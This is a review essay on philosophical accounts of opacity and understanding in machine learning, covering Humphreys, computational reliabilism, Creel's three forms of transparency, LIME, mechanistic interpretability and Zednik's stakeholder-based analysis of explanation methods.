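# Opacity and understanding in machine learning: the accounts of Sullivan, Zednik and Creel

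## Opacity in computer models before 2019

In the philosophy of science, a system is opaque to a person who does not know the parts or steps that would explain what it does, and transparent to someone who knows some or all of them. Philosophers first worried about opacity in computer simulations, which scientists use to work out how a climate, a galaxy or an epidemic might develop, because a simulation runs through far more steps than anyone can check. The worry became more pressing with machine learning, in which a program gets its abilities from data rather than from a programmer's rules. Between 2019 and 2021, after some fifteen years of debate about simulations, the philosophers of science Kathleen Creel, Carlos Zednik and Emily Sullivan each published an account of what opacity in machine learning is and when it matters.

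### How a deep neural network comes about

Most of the systems in question are deep neural networks. A deep neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of simple units called artificial neurons. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The developers choose the architecture (how many layers there are, and which units connect to which), the data and the learning rule, but training sets the weights, which usually start out as random numbers. During training the computer takes an example, such as a photograph of a mole that a doctor has labelled harmless, compares the network's output with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for all the examples, often many times, until the errors are few.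 Nobody can follow all these adjustments, because networks usually have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions (Buijsman and Durán 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*).

The people who build a neural network can read every number in the trained network, but they do not know what most of the numbers are for. In a physicist's simulation, a term in an equation stands for temperature or pressure because somebody wrote it to stand for that. But a weight of 0.037 on one of a network's forty million connections stands for nothing that a person could name, and its effect depends on all the other weights.

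### Humphreys' definition

Most of this literature uses a definition of opacity that comes from a debate about simulations. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that they do raise new problems, because they displace humans from the centre of knowledge production. On Humphreys' definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time exactly when that person does not then know every "epistemically relevant element" of it. That phrase can provisionally be read as covering whatever one would have to know to explain or justify the result.

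Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the example of a tiny program that prints a greeting. Its execution is not opaque to someone who knows the processor's circuits and writes the program in machine code, but it is opaque to nearly everyone else, though they could study and catch up. Relevance also varies between people. Humphreys remarks that one mathematician needs a certain step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count.

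The definition also makes opacity a gap in what somebody knows about a machine, rather than a property of the machine alone, like its weight. Calling a model opaque is therefore incomplete without specifying to whom. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that people differ in their interests as well as their knowledge, and that there is often no common standard for which elements matter. Humphreys says only that which elements matter will depend on the kind of process, a question that Zednik later takes up.

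By this standard, almost everything is opaque to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) gives the example of how printers bind books. Humphreys therefore added a stronger notion, *essential* opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements of the process. More study or time will not help, and a process that is essentially opaque to one human is so to all humans.

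Durán and Formanek propose a common-sense reading of "impossible" here, as beyond the limits of human time, space and mental capacity. On this reading, most scientific computing is essentially opaque. If the word meant logically impossible, hardly anything would be, since, as they point out, there is no contradiction in a person checking a billion steps one after another. The common-sense reading seems right, but it ties essential opacity to checking every step, and understanding often takes much less, as when an accountant understands a spreadsheet without redoing its additions.

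### Climate models and their kludges

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argued that the way scientists build climate models is another obstacle to understanding them, besides the number of steps. A global model combines sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land with simplified stand-ins for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Over the years, modellers add new pieces and adjust the rest so that the whole model still performs. Many of these adjustments are kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical motive.

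O’Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, explains in detail why Lenhard and Winsberg think this rules out a certain kind of understanding. The sub-models interact while the program runs, so the output is not a sum of their separate results. Modellers write a kludge to suit the model as it stands at the time, and later pieces come to depend on it, which makes it hard to remove. If modellers install a new treatment of clouds and the model's response to air pollution changes, the cause may be the new treatment itself, its interaction with the vegetation or the chemistry, or an old fix that had been cancelling out an error in the old clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that nobody can tell how much each sub-model contributes to the whole model's successes and failures.

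They also had evidence from practice. Since the 1990s, research groups have run their models on common tasks to compare them. One early aim was to trace the models' strengths and weaknesses to particular components. A large review of the first such project, in 1998, still listed unexplained errors, and by the third phase of its successor the organisers barely mentioned this aim in their proposals.

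In the abstract of their 2010 paper, Lenhard and Winsberg call this understanding "extremely difficult or even impossible", and in the text they say that no method can achieve one form of transparency. O'Loughlin objects that climate scientists routinely trace errors to components. When one American model produced temperatures that were too high with new emissions data, its modellers ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found the main cause in the components that produce clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that finding the main cause is not the same as measuring how much it contributed to the error. But as O'Loughlin notes, that answer could be given to any diagnosis, and they themselves grant that modellers have tracked down some errors. "Impossible" is therefore too strong, though "extremely difficult" looks about right if tracing one error takes nearly 300 runs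 of a climate model.

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys wrote that where scientists cannot remove opacity, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency". He advised them to improve their models by trial and error and to treat the path from the equations to the solutions as a black box. Creel (2020) quotes this advice and rejects it in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*.

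### Trust without transparency

Anyone who takes the advice must still explain why an opaque model's results should be believed. Durán and Formanek answer with *computational reliabilism*. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next is likely to be good too, which does not follow when a bad machine makes a good cup by luck. The drinker does not need to know how the machine works. Similarly, a scientist can be justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation even if the simulation is essentially opaque.

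Durán and Formanek do ask for reasons to think a simulation reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which compares differently built models to see whether they agree;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak when it stands alone.

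For robustness, Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy that began from the same starting conditions. One followed individual people, and the other followed whole populations linked by travel. Each source needs its own support. A simulation that uses a faulty random-number generator deserves no trust, however careful the rest of it is. Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where this chain of support ends.

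Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning, using an example meant to distinguish it from transparency. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on some 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán holds that this result does not justify believing that a given person is a criminal, because facial traits alone are no ground for such a belief, and that listing the features behind the score would not help. The example counts against relying on accuracy but less against transparency, since Durán concedes in a footnote that a method of explanation might show that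 the network took nothing scientifically relevant into account.

The main objection to computational reliabilism is that a computer program's good record may be poor evidence of how it will perform. A record supports a forecast if the tested cases represent the untested ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner (2014) that software does not meet this condition. Programs branch, doing one thing if the input has some feature and another if it does not. Twenty-seven such branches in a row give more than a hundred million possible paths, and an error on one path may leave no sign on its neighbours. Testers cannot try every path, and they cannot use ordinary statistics to work out how the errors are spread. Ramón Alvarado, who argues against the view in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) and later work, adds that knowledge of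 a device's inner workings matters most to people who want to know how it fails.

This argument fits conventional code better than neural networks, which put every input through much the same arithmetic, but networks have a similar problem. Buijsman and Durán describe a network that replaced the treatment of clouds in a climate model and did very well on its tests. It failed once the sea surface was more than 4 kelvin warmer than in its training data, and people use climate models to learn about a warmer world. Buijsman and Durán admit that computational reliabilism does not specify how to combine the sources of reliability, or how to find the range of cases over which a model deserves trust. Verification is also much less effective for a trained network, because nobody specified in advance what the weights should compute.

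Humphreys raised the related objection that a few grotesque errors should end our trust in an algorithm, however rare they are. Durán's reply, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), sets out conditions intended to prevent such errors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the most recent restatement of the view, is more cautious and applies it to teams of people and AI systems. In this version, reliability provides "defeasible reasons", which further evidence can overturn, for using an output in action and deliberation. This makes the view easier to defend, but it remains a theory of when to rely on an answer, which someone can do without learning why the answer is true.

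### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch

People also call systems opaque for other, largely unrelated reasons. Writing in 2016 about machine learning in public life, Jenna Burrell distinguished three. A company or government may keep its system secret, the people the system affects may lack the technical skill to read it, or the way machine learning arrives at its results may not match the way humans reason.

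Disclosure laws can reduce opacity that comes from secrecy, as can reverse engineering, which outsiders have tried on the German credit score SCHUFA. Education can reduce opacity that comes from lack of skill. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) have since extended the list to eight sources, including lost knowledge, such as when the last programmers who know an old language retire.

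The mismatch would remain even if experts were shown everything about the model, and it is the kind of opacity discussed in the rest of this report. Burrell traces it to "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality". Each weight can vary independently, so training a network with a million weights means searching a space of a million dimensions for a point where the error is low. An ordinary search does not favour points where the calculation breaks into steps that a person would recognise. The resulting network may correctly classify a picture of a panda but label it a gibbon after a few well-chosen pixels are changed.

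### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Scientists usually want to understand a model's *target phenomenon*, the thing in the world that they use the model to study, such as a disease or the climate, rather than the model for its own sake. A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. A parent can learn from a digital thermometer that a child has a fever without knowing how the sensor works. Someone could also know every line of a program and still be unsure whether anything in the world behaves as the program does.

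AlphaFold 2 is a network that predicts the shape into which a protein folds. Buijsman and Durán quote two structural biologists who point out that it accurately predicts the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain never takes this shape alone or without the iron-bearing molecule that it holds. The network therefore cannot have reached its prediction by retracing what happens in a cell. A complete account of the network's workings would explain the prediction but might still not explain how proteins fold. Some philosophers go further and hold that machine learning finds only correlations, and so can never explain a phenomenon by its causes. Sullivan's account centres on the evidence that connects a model to its target, and Sullivan calls a lack of this evidence link uncertainty.

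Explanations of a phenomenon also differ in how much they claim. Suppose the kitchen floor is wet in the morning. The dishwasher may have leaked, or the dog may have upset its bowl. Someone who describes how water could get from the dishwasher to the middle of the floor has given a *how-possibly explanation*, an account of how something could come about, without evidence that it did come about that way. If the same person then pulls out the dishwasher, finds a split hose and a trail of water, and sees that the bowl is still full, the description becomes a *how-actually explanation*, an account of what in fact caused the phenomenon, even if its wording stays the same.

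In "Understanding from Machine Learning Models", first published online in 2019, Sullivan asks whether scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing how the model works. In a paper published in 2020, Creel asks what there is to know about a complex computational system and which part of that knowledge a given task requires. In "Solving the Black Box Problem", which appeared in a journal in 2021, Zednik asks what the different people who deal with an AI system need explained to them.

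## Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel thinks scientists are right to want transparency, for two reasons. First, it helps them explain phenomena. On several leading accounts, explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism, that is, the parts involved and how they act on one another. Someone who sees only a system's inputs and outputs cannot describe either. Second, transparency helps scientists detect *artifacts*, Creel's word for results or behaviour that a system's designers did not expect or want. Scientists often cannot work out the answer without the program, so they can check a result only by looking at how the program produced it.

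Both reasons apply at the Large Hadron Collider, where the detectors register about 600 million particle collisions a second and the computers discard all but about a hundred. Physicists there have considered using deep learning to sort the collisions because it is faster. But nobody could then reconstruct why the system kept one collision and discarded another, and some of the physicists called the change "a nightmare".

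Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency by what a person may know, or be missing, about a system. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the system follows, *structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and *run transparency* is knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data.

### Algorithm, code and run

Functional transparency means knowing a program's algorithm, the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as a method for sorting a list, and many different programs can carry out the same one. Creel's example of a program that lacks functional transparency comes from genetic programming, in which a computer combines fragments of code into programs, runs them on a task, then swaps and randomly alters pieces of the best performers before the next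 round. The resulting program may be so long and strange that nobody can say what algorithm it follows. A climate model can also lack functional transparency if kludges, or improvised fixes, have changed what it computes while it still seems to follow a tidy algorithm.

Structural transparency requires more than the ability to read the code. A programmer may use a ready-made function for integration, misjudge how it treats some kinds of data, and get a plausible number from the wrong calculation. Creel found such errors in cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and discovered coding errors that the field had not known about. The example is slightly awkward for Creel, because the scientists noticed the errors by comparing outputs, much as Durán and Formanek recommend to people who do without transparency. They used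 their knowledge of the code afterwards, to check details such as the accuracy of the integration.

Some faults come from the hardware or the input data rather than the algorithm or the code. When balloon-borne telescopes measure the cosmic microwave background, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Only someone who knows about the hardware and the stored data on that flight can pinpoint the error. The risk scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend often draw on the number of earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the score carries that bias into sentencing. Someone who read the program without knowing where the arrest data came from could not find the bias.

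### Why tracing every step is not enough

Creel holds that a person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. Here Creel disagrees with Humphreys, who thought a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. Creel replies that speed is not the obstacle, since a modern computer does even a trivial sum too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards. Length is a more serious obstacle, because checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime.

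Someone with time to trace every step would know that each followed from the one before, but might still not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. Tracing one input through to its output also reveals little about other inputs, because some paths are very short, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, and there are infinitely many possible inputs. Creel concludes that a person needs a model of the program's parts and their relations that lets them predict how it will treat untried inputs.

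Even a map of a neural network's parts is not enough to understand it, because the parts are simple and very numerous. The perceptron, a 1958 ancestor of today's networks, has a single output unit, which gives 1 if its weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Anyone can see why it gave a 1. With a network of thousands of units, a person could still calculate every unit's response to a photograph, layer by layer, and correctly predict the network's label. But they would not know why the network gets this photograph right, or why another network might classify it differently.

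This person does not know the *learned algorithm*, the procedure that the trained weights carry out to get from photograph to label, which nobody wrote. The developers chose the *learning algorithm*, which adjusts the weights during training, and can describe it in full. Creel applies "functional transparency" to both and leaves the difference to a footnote, inviting others to subdivide the term. The distinction deserves more prominence, since a company could publish its entire training method and leave the learned algorithm as opaque as before.

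The distinction also weakens the claim that the forms are fully independent. If structural transparency is knowledge of how code carries out an algorithm, it is hard to see how anyone could have it without knowing the algorithm. The person with the photograph seems to have it without knowing the algorithm, but only because they know one algorithm (multiply, add, pass the result on) and not another. It is safer to claim that knowing the algorithm does not guarantee knowing the code, and that knowing every step does not guarantee knowing the algorithm, which is all Creel needs to argue against Humphreys.

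### LIME

Partial transparency may still be possible when full transparency is not. Creel's main example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a post hoc method, meaning that it explains a finished system from outside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME takes one output of a model and searches for a much simpler model that behaves similarly for inputs close to the one that produced that output.

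It first rewrites the input as a list of features that a person can recognise and that are either present or absent, such as words in a text or patches of an image. Then it makes many altered copies with some of the features removed, runs the original model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input. Finally it looks for the simple model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

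L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

f(z) is the original model's output for the altered copy z, g(z) is the simple model's output, and π(z) is the copy's weight. L is the total squared error, weighted so that errors near the original input count most. Ω penalizes complexity. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models, which add up a number for each feature, and set the penalty to infinity for any model with more than a fixed number of features.

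Suppose a classifier gives a patient with sneezing and a headache a 0.90 probability of flu. With two symptoms there are only four possible records, and LIME might weight them like this:

| Record | Classifier's output | Weight | Best linear model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing and headache (the patient) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Sneezing only | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Headache only | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
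| Neither | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The linear model with the smallest weighted error, 0.004, starts at 0.20 and adds 0.46 for sneezing and 0.26 for a headache. It is off by 0.02 for the actual patient and by 0.10 for the record with neither symptom, which had the lowest weight. The doctor sees a short list with sneezing at the top. If the penalty allowed only one feature, the list would contain only sneezing.

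Even in this tiny case, the list leaves out how the symptoms interact. In the classifier, a headache adds 0.40 to the probability if the patient is not sneezing but only 0.20 if they are. The linear model has a single number for headaches, so it cannot represent this difference.

Creel counts LIME's output as partial functional transparency because it identifies the features that mattered to one decision, in terms that a doctor can use. She accepts that the diagnostic system never builds a linear model or weighs a few discrete symptoms, and she calls the output an "ersatz explanation". But a printout of the system's actual steps would be useless to the doctor. LIME adds nothing to structural or run transparency.

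LIME can expose artifacts that a classifier's accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it got 94 per cent of the test posts right. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

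### The dumbbells with arms

Creel's other example is a set of pictures from Google. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) wanted to find out what an image classifier had learned to detect. They started with random noise and gradually changed it towards an image the network would classify as, say, a banana, while keeping neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in natural images. When they did this for dumbbells, the resulting pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Google later released the code as DeepDream.

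Creel classes this as run transparency because the researchers learned something about the training data from the pictures. The label does not fit well, because run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, and the pictures do not show how the network handled any particular photograph. They directly show that arms raise the network's score for "dumbbell", which is a fact about the learned algorithm and so belongs under functional transparency. Mordvintsev and colleagues infer the point about the training data from this, and they introduce it with a "maybe". Creel could answer that training is itself a run, with the photographs as its input data. But then researchers would get run transparency by going through the photographs and counting the arms.

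Creel also questions whether the arms were a mistake. People make dumbbells to lift them, so a lifting arm might reasonably be part of the concept. The researchers called it a failure because they already had a view of what a dumbbell essentially is. Even when transparency shows what a network responds to, someone still has to decide whether the network should respond to it.

### Idealisation or rationalisation

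A well-known objection to LIME and similar methods is that they describe a system that does not exist. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. She also argued that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, considers the objection that LIME's explanatory model computes a different function from the original and sometimes gives different answers. According to the objection, a model with both faults probably provides no significant understanding, so LIME provides none. Fleisher grants both faults but denies that they rule out understanding, since respectable scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, but students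 who learn it do come to understand something about gases. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an *idealisation*. It makes a model simple enough to grasp, shows which factors make no difference, and brings out one pattern among many. Fleisher argues that LIME does all of this, for example when it greys out the parts of a picture that hardly affected the label.

That is a good answer to the charge that post hoc explanations cannot work in principle, but it does not show that LIME's falsehoods are harmless in the way the gas law's are. Physicists can add the interactions between molecules back into the equation term by term and show that they hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure they use a different law. In *SIDEs* (short for "separating idealisations from deceptive explanations"), Sullivan (2024) asks whether explanation methods can pass a comparable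 test. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed for simplicity that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres. The modellers later had to remove this idealisation because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

Sullivan considers several tests. A strict one requires the explanatory model to give the same output as the original for every input. Another requires the original model to make the same decision without the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. In the flu example, suppose the classifier diagnoses flu when the score is above 0.50, and LIME lists only sneezing. Removing the headache leaves a score of 0.70, so the explanation passes the second test for this patient.

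In one comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best explanation method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers have hidden the most important feature from both LIME and the related method SHAP. Sullivan knew of no experiment that directly tests what happens when the supposedly irrelevant features are removed, but took these results as a bad sign. Creel had already suggested in *Opening the Black Box* (2021) that highlighting the important inputs misleads unless we can also explain why the rest are irrelevant and why small changes to the input leave the output stable.

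Sullivan's standard depends on the purpose and the audience. An explanation that is usually right may be good enough for a developer looking for bugs, but someone refused a loan wants the actual reason. People who use the gas law also generally know where it is inaccurate, while loan applicants have no such background. Fleisher admits that different methods often disagree and that successful uses may be rare for now. The defence of LIME as an idealisation is therefore best read as a condition that each use has to meet, and the evidence so far suggests that many uses do not meet it.

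*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on fake reviews, warns that even explanations faithful to a model's internals can strike users as opaque or arbitrary.

### Looking for the learned algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm a model has learned, instead of approximating it from outside. In Creel's terms, they seek functional transparency by way of structure. They work out what groups of neurons do and how those groups interact, and from this they reconstruct the algorithm.

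Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that society needs this kind of explanation for safety. Methods such as LIME answer narrow questions for particular people, and those answers do not together explain how the whole system works. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers studying the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

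Kästner and Crook want what they call *holistic* explanations, as distinct from the "global" ones already common in explainable AI. A chart of how a model's output changes on average with a patient's age is global because it covers the whole model, but it doesn't show how the model's parts work together.

Their main case is a circuit, a group of connected neurons that together perform a function. Olah, who had worked on the dumbbell pictures, studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 with several colleagues. They used the same kind of picture to see what neurons in the first five convolutional layers respond to, and sorted the neurons into families. Then they traced the connections back from neurons that seemed to detect curves. Simple edge detectors feed into detectors of rough lines, which feed into detectors of lines and early curves, which combine into detectors of full curves.

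To check whether the neurons were only recognising a few particular curved objects, the team showed them artificial curves. The neurons responded whatever the curves' colour or filling. One researcher then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, following the team's account, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. This is strong evidence for the account, because a wrong one would have been unlikely to produce a working copy.

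The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does. It accounts for one ability in the early layers of one network and does not explain how the network gets from detecting curves to recognising dumbbells. Kästner and Crook offer it as a proof of principle and concede that this research takes far more time and labour than applying a ready-made method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic in this sense:

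- it concerns the neural network itself, and not the larger product built around it;
- it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions;
- it traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output;
- evidence could show it to be false.

The requirement that the parts be real excludes LIME, whose linear model is not part of the original system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match what happens in the model's layers. Sullivan's strict test checks only for behavioural faithfulness. The hand-built circuit comes closer to explanatory faithfulness, because the team compared the responses of neurons inside the network as well as the final labels.

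The programme depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. The curve circuit supports this conjecture for one simple function. If the conjecture is false for more complex functions, a person could trace every connection in a network and still not have functional transparency. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing the behaviour of a safety-critical system may require much more detail than monitoring or steering it.

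## Zednik on who needs which explanation

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, asks who needs to know what about a system, whereas Creel asks what there is to know. Humphreys' definition of opacity leaves open which elements of a system are epistemically relevant. Zednik treats an element as something like a step in turning inputs into outputs, and considers it relevant to a person if they can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

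Zednik leaves the word "explain" broad on purpose. Someone could explain a computer's behaviour by the magnetisation of its hardware, by a string of binary digits, or by the goal that the string stands for, much as people explain human behaviour by neurons, computations or beliefs. He counts all these explanations as legitimate, but they are not equally useful to everyone. A developer may want to know what a network's internal categories are, while customers want to know which facts about themselves affected its output. He concludes that there are many black box problems rather than one, because the same system is opaque to different people for different reasons.

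### Six roles and a score of 0.794

Zednik takes his list of people from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who in 2018 described six roles that people can have around a machine learning system. Their example is a bank's loan software, which has learned from earlier customers how income, age and home address relate to repaying a loan. For one new applicant, the software sets the variable RISK to 0.794.

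| Role | At the bank | What this person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the data | The date of birth goes in as YYYYMMDD, and RISK is the number to pass on |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides | 0.794 means a relatively high risk |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Which facts, such as a low income, contributed to the result |
| Data-subject | Earlier customers whose records trained the software | Which of their personal data the training set contains |
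| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer | Whether the software has learned to link a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Creator | The developer | Which internal variables lead from the data to 0.794, so as to change them |

The roles also provide a standard for judging explanations. In the abstract of the journal version, *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), Zednik says that answers should "allow these stakeholders to perform their roles". Even an accurate explanation fails by this standard if it leaves the applicant unable to contest a refusal.

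The standard makes opacity very broad. It covers a teller who does not know the date format, even though the user manual gives it and few people would call that a black box problem. The examiner and the developer have a different problem, because nobody has written down what they need to know.

### What, why, how and where

Zednik sorts these needs using a framework from David Marr, a neuroscientist whose book *Vision* (1982) proposed that a full explanation of an information-processing system covers three levels. One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level covers what the register does and why. It adds, and addition is appropriate because the bill should not depend on the order in which goods are rung up. The *algorithmic* level covers the procedure, such as adding digits from the right and carrying. The *implementational* level covers the gears or chips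 that carry it out.

Zednik draws four questions from the three levels:

- *What* does the system do? The answer is a function f from the system's input states to its output states. In the bank, f gives a value of RISK for every combination of INCOME, date of birth and address.
- *Why* does it do that? The answer is a regularity f′ in the world, here between people's actual circumstances and their repayment of loans, together with the fact that f tracks it.
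- *How* does it do that? The answer describes the intermediate states and the steps between them.
- *Where* does it happen? The answer names the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Operators mostly ask what the system does. Executors, examiners, data-subjects and decision-subjects mostly ask why, and creators ask how and where. Where-questions can matter to others too. For example, someone whose records are stored "in the cloud" may want to know which country's laws protect them.

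Surprisingly, most people around the system in this scheme need to look at the world rather than inside the machine. The applicant wants to know that people with low incomes have tended to default and that the software picked this up, and has no use for the value of a variable called INCOME. This answers the applicant's why-question without necessarily giving a good reason for the decision, since f may track a regularity that held only in the training data, or one that a bank should not use.

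The division between why-questions and how-questions is less clear for examiners. Zednik assigns them why-questions in the body of the preprint but adds how-questions in its conclusion, and the conclusion seems more accurate. For example, an examiner may find that software that never receives an applicant's birthplace relies heavily on the home address. Whether the network uses the address as a stand-in for birthplace could depend on the categories it forms between input and output.

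### Heatmaps

Zednik then tests existing methods against the four questions. A *heatmap* marks the parts of an input that most affected the output, for instance by colouring the pixels of a photograph. One way to make a heatmap is *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the network's output and divides responsibility for it among the units of the layer below, then among the units below those, until every pixel has a share. In its simplest form the rule is:

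R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> (a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>k</sub>w<sub>kj</sub>) × R<sub>j</sub>

R<sub>j</sub> is the relevance of a unit j in the upper layer, a<sub>i</sub> is the activity of a unit i in the layer below, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight between them. Suppose an upper unit has a relevance of 0.9 and received an input of 4 from one lower unit and 2 from another. The first gets two-thirds of the relevance, 0.6, and the second gets 0.3. A lower unit's relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the units above it.

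A heatmap helps answer what-questions because it shows which parts of the input f depends on. If RISK looks absurdly high, the teller should first check the most relevant inputs. A wrongly formatted date of birth is more likely to be the cause than a misspelled surname. Hackers can use the same information to find small changes to an input that will make the system produce a wrong output.

Heatmaps can also answer a why-question if the marked pixels look like something recognizable. In one of Zednik's examples, a network labels a handwritten digit "2" and the marked pixels form a 2, so the network seems to be responding to the digit. He contrasts this with a well-known story, probably apocryphal, about a network that was trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs showed all the friendly tanks in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network learned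 to distinguish the weather instead. A heatmap would probably have marked the sky, and an officer deciding whether to fire would want to know that the network was responding to the weather.

Researchers using this method derive their answer about the world from the network's own weights and activity, so "looking out" describes what the answer is about rather than how they find it. The method also depends on a person recognising what the marked pixels show. Machine learning is useful partly because it finds regularities that people have missed, and people may not recognise anything in a heatmap of one of these. Zednik suggests LIME and similar approximations for such cases, but admits that they may oversimplify. Other critics doubt that heatmaps are good evidence even when they look sensible.

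### Feature detectors and probes

How-questions need different methods, such as looking for feature detectors. A *feature detector* is a unit or small group of units that responds reliably to a feature, when few others do, and that makes a real difference to the output. Zednik's example is a 2018 study by David Bau and colleagues of networks that generate realistic pictures of churches and their surroundings. The researchers found units that corresponded to trees. When they switched these units off (*ablated* them), the trees disappeared from the pictures, and when they switched the units on, trees appeared. They also found units that caused unwanted smudges of texture and improved the pictures by ablating them.

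Zednik notes that, strictly speaking, these units generate features rather than detect them. But the study shows why creators care about how-questions. A developer who knows which units produce the smudges can remove the smudges without changing the rest of the picture.

This works only if a few units carry the information. Networks often spread a piece of information over a whole layer, in which case researchers can use a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from the network's activity. Zednik, who calls probes diagnostic classifiers, describes how Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues used them in 2018 on networks that had learned to do sums with brackets. The networks processed each sum from left to right, one symbol at a time.

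A network could compute the sum (5-((2-3)+7)) by either of two strategies. A *recursive* strategy works out the inner brackets first: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. A *cumulative* strategy keeps a running total and flips the signs where the brackets require it: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both give −1, so we can't tell from the network's answer which strategy it used. In Marr's terms, the two strategies compute the same f. But their intermediate results differ. Just after processing the 3, the network should hold −1 if it follows the recursive strategy and 6 if it follows the cumulative one. Hupkes and colleagues trained probes for both sets of intermediate results, and the results fitted the cumulative strategy better.

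The researchers had to think of both strategies beforehand. If the network had used a third one that nobody had imagined, the probes could at best have shown that neither guess fitted well.

### Reading information and using it

Zednik saw another weakness in probes. It was unclear to him how anyone could use a probe's readings to change a network's behaviour systematically, whereas researchers can switch a feature detector off and observe the effect.

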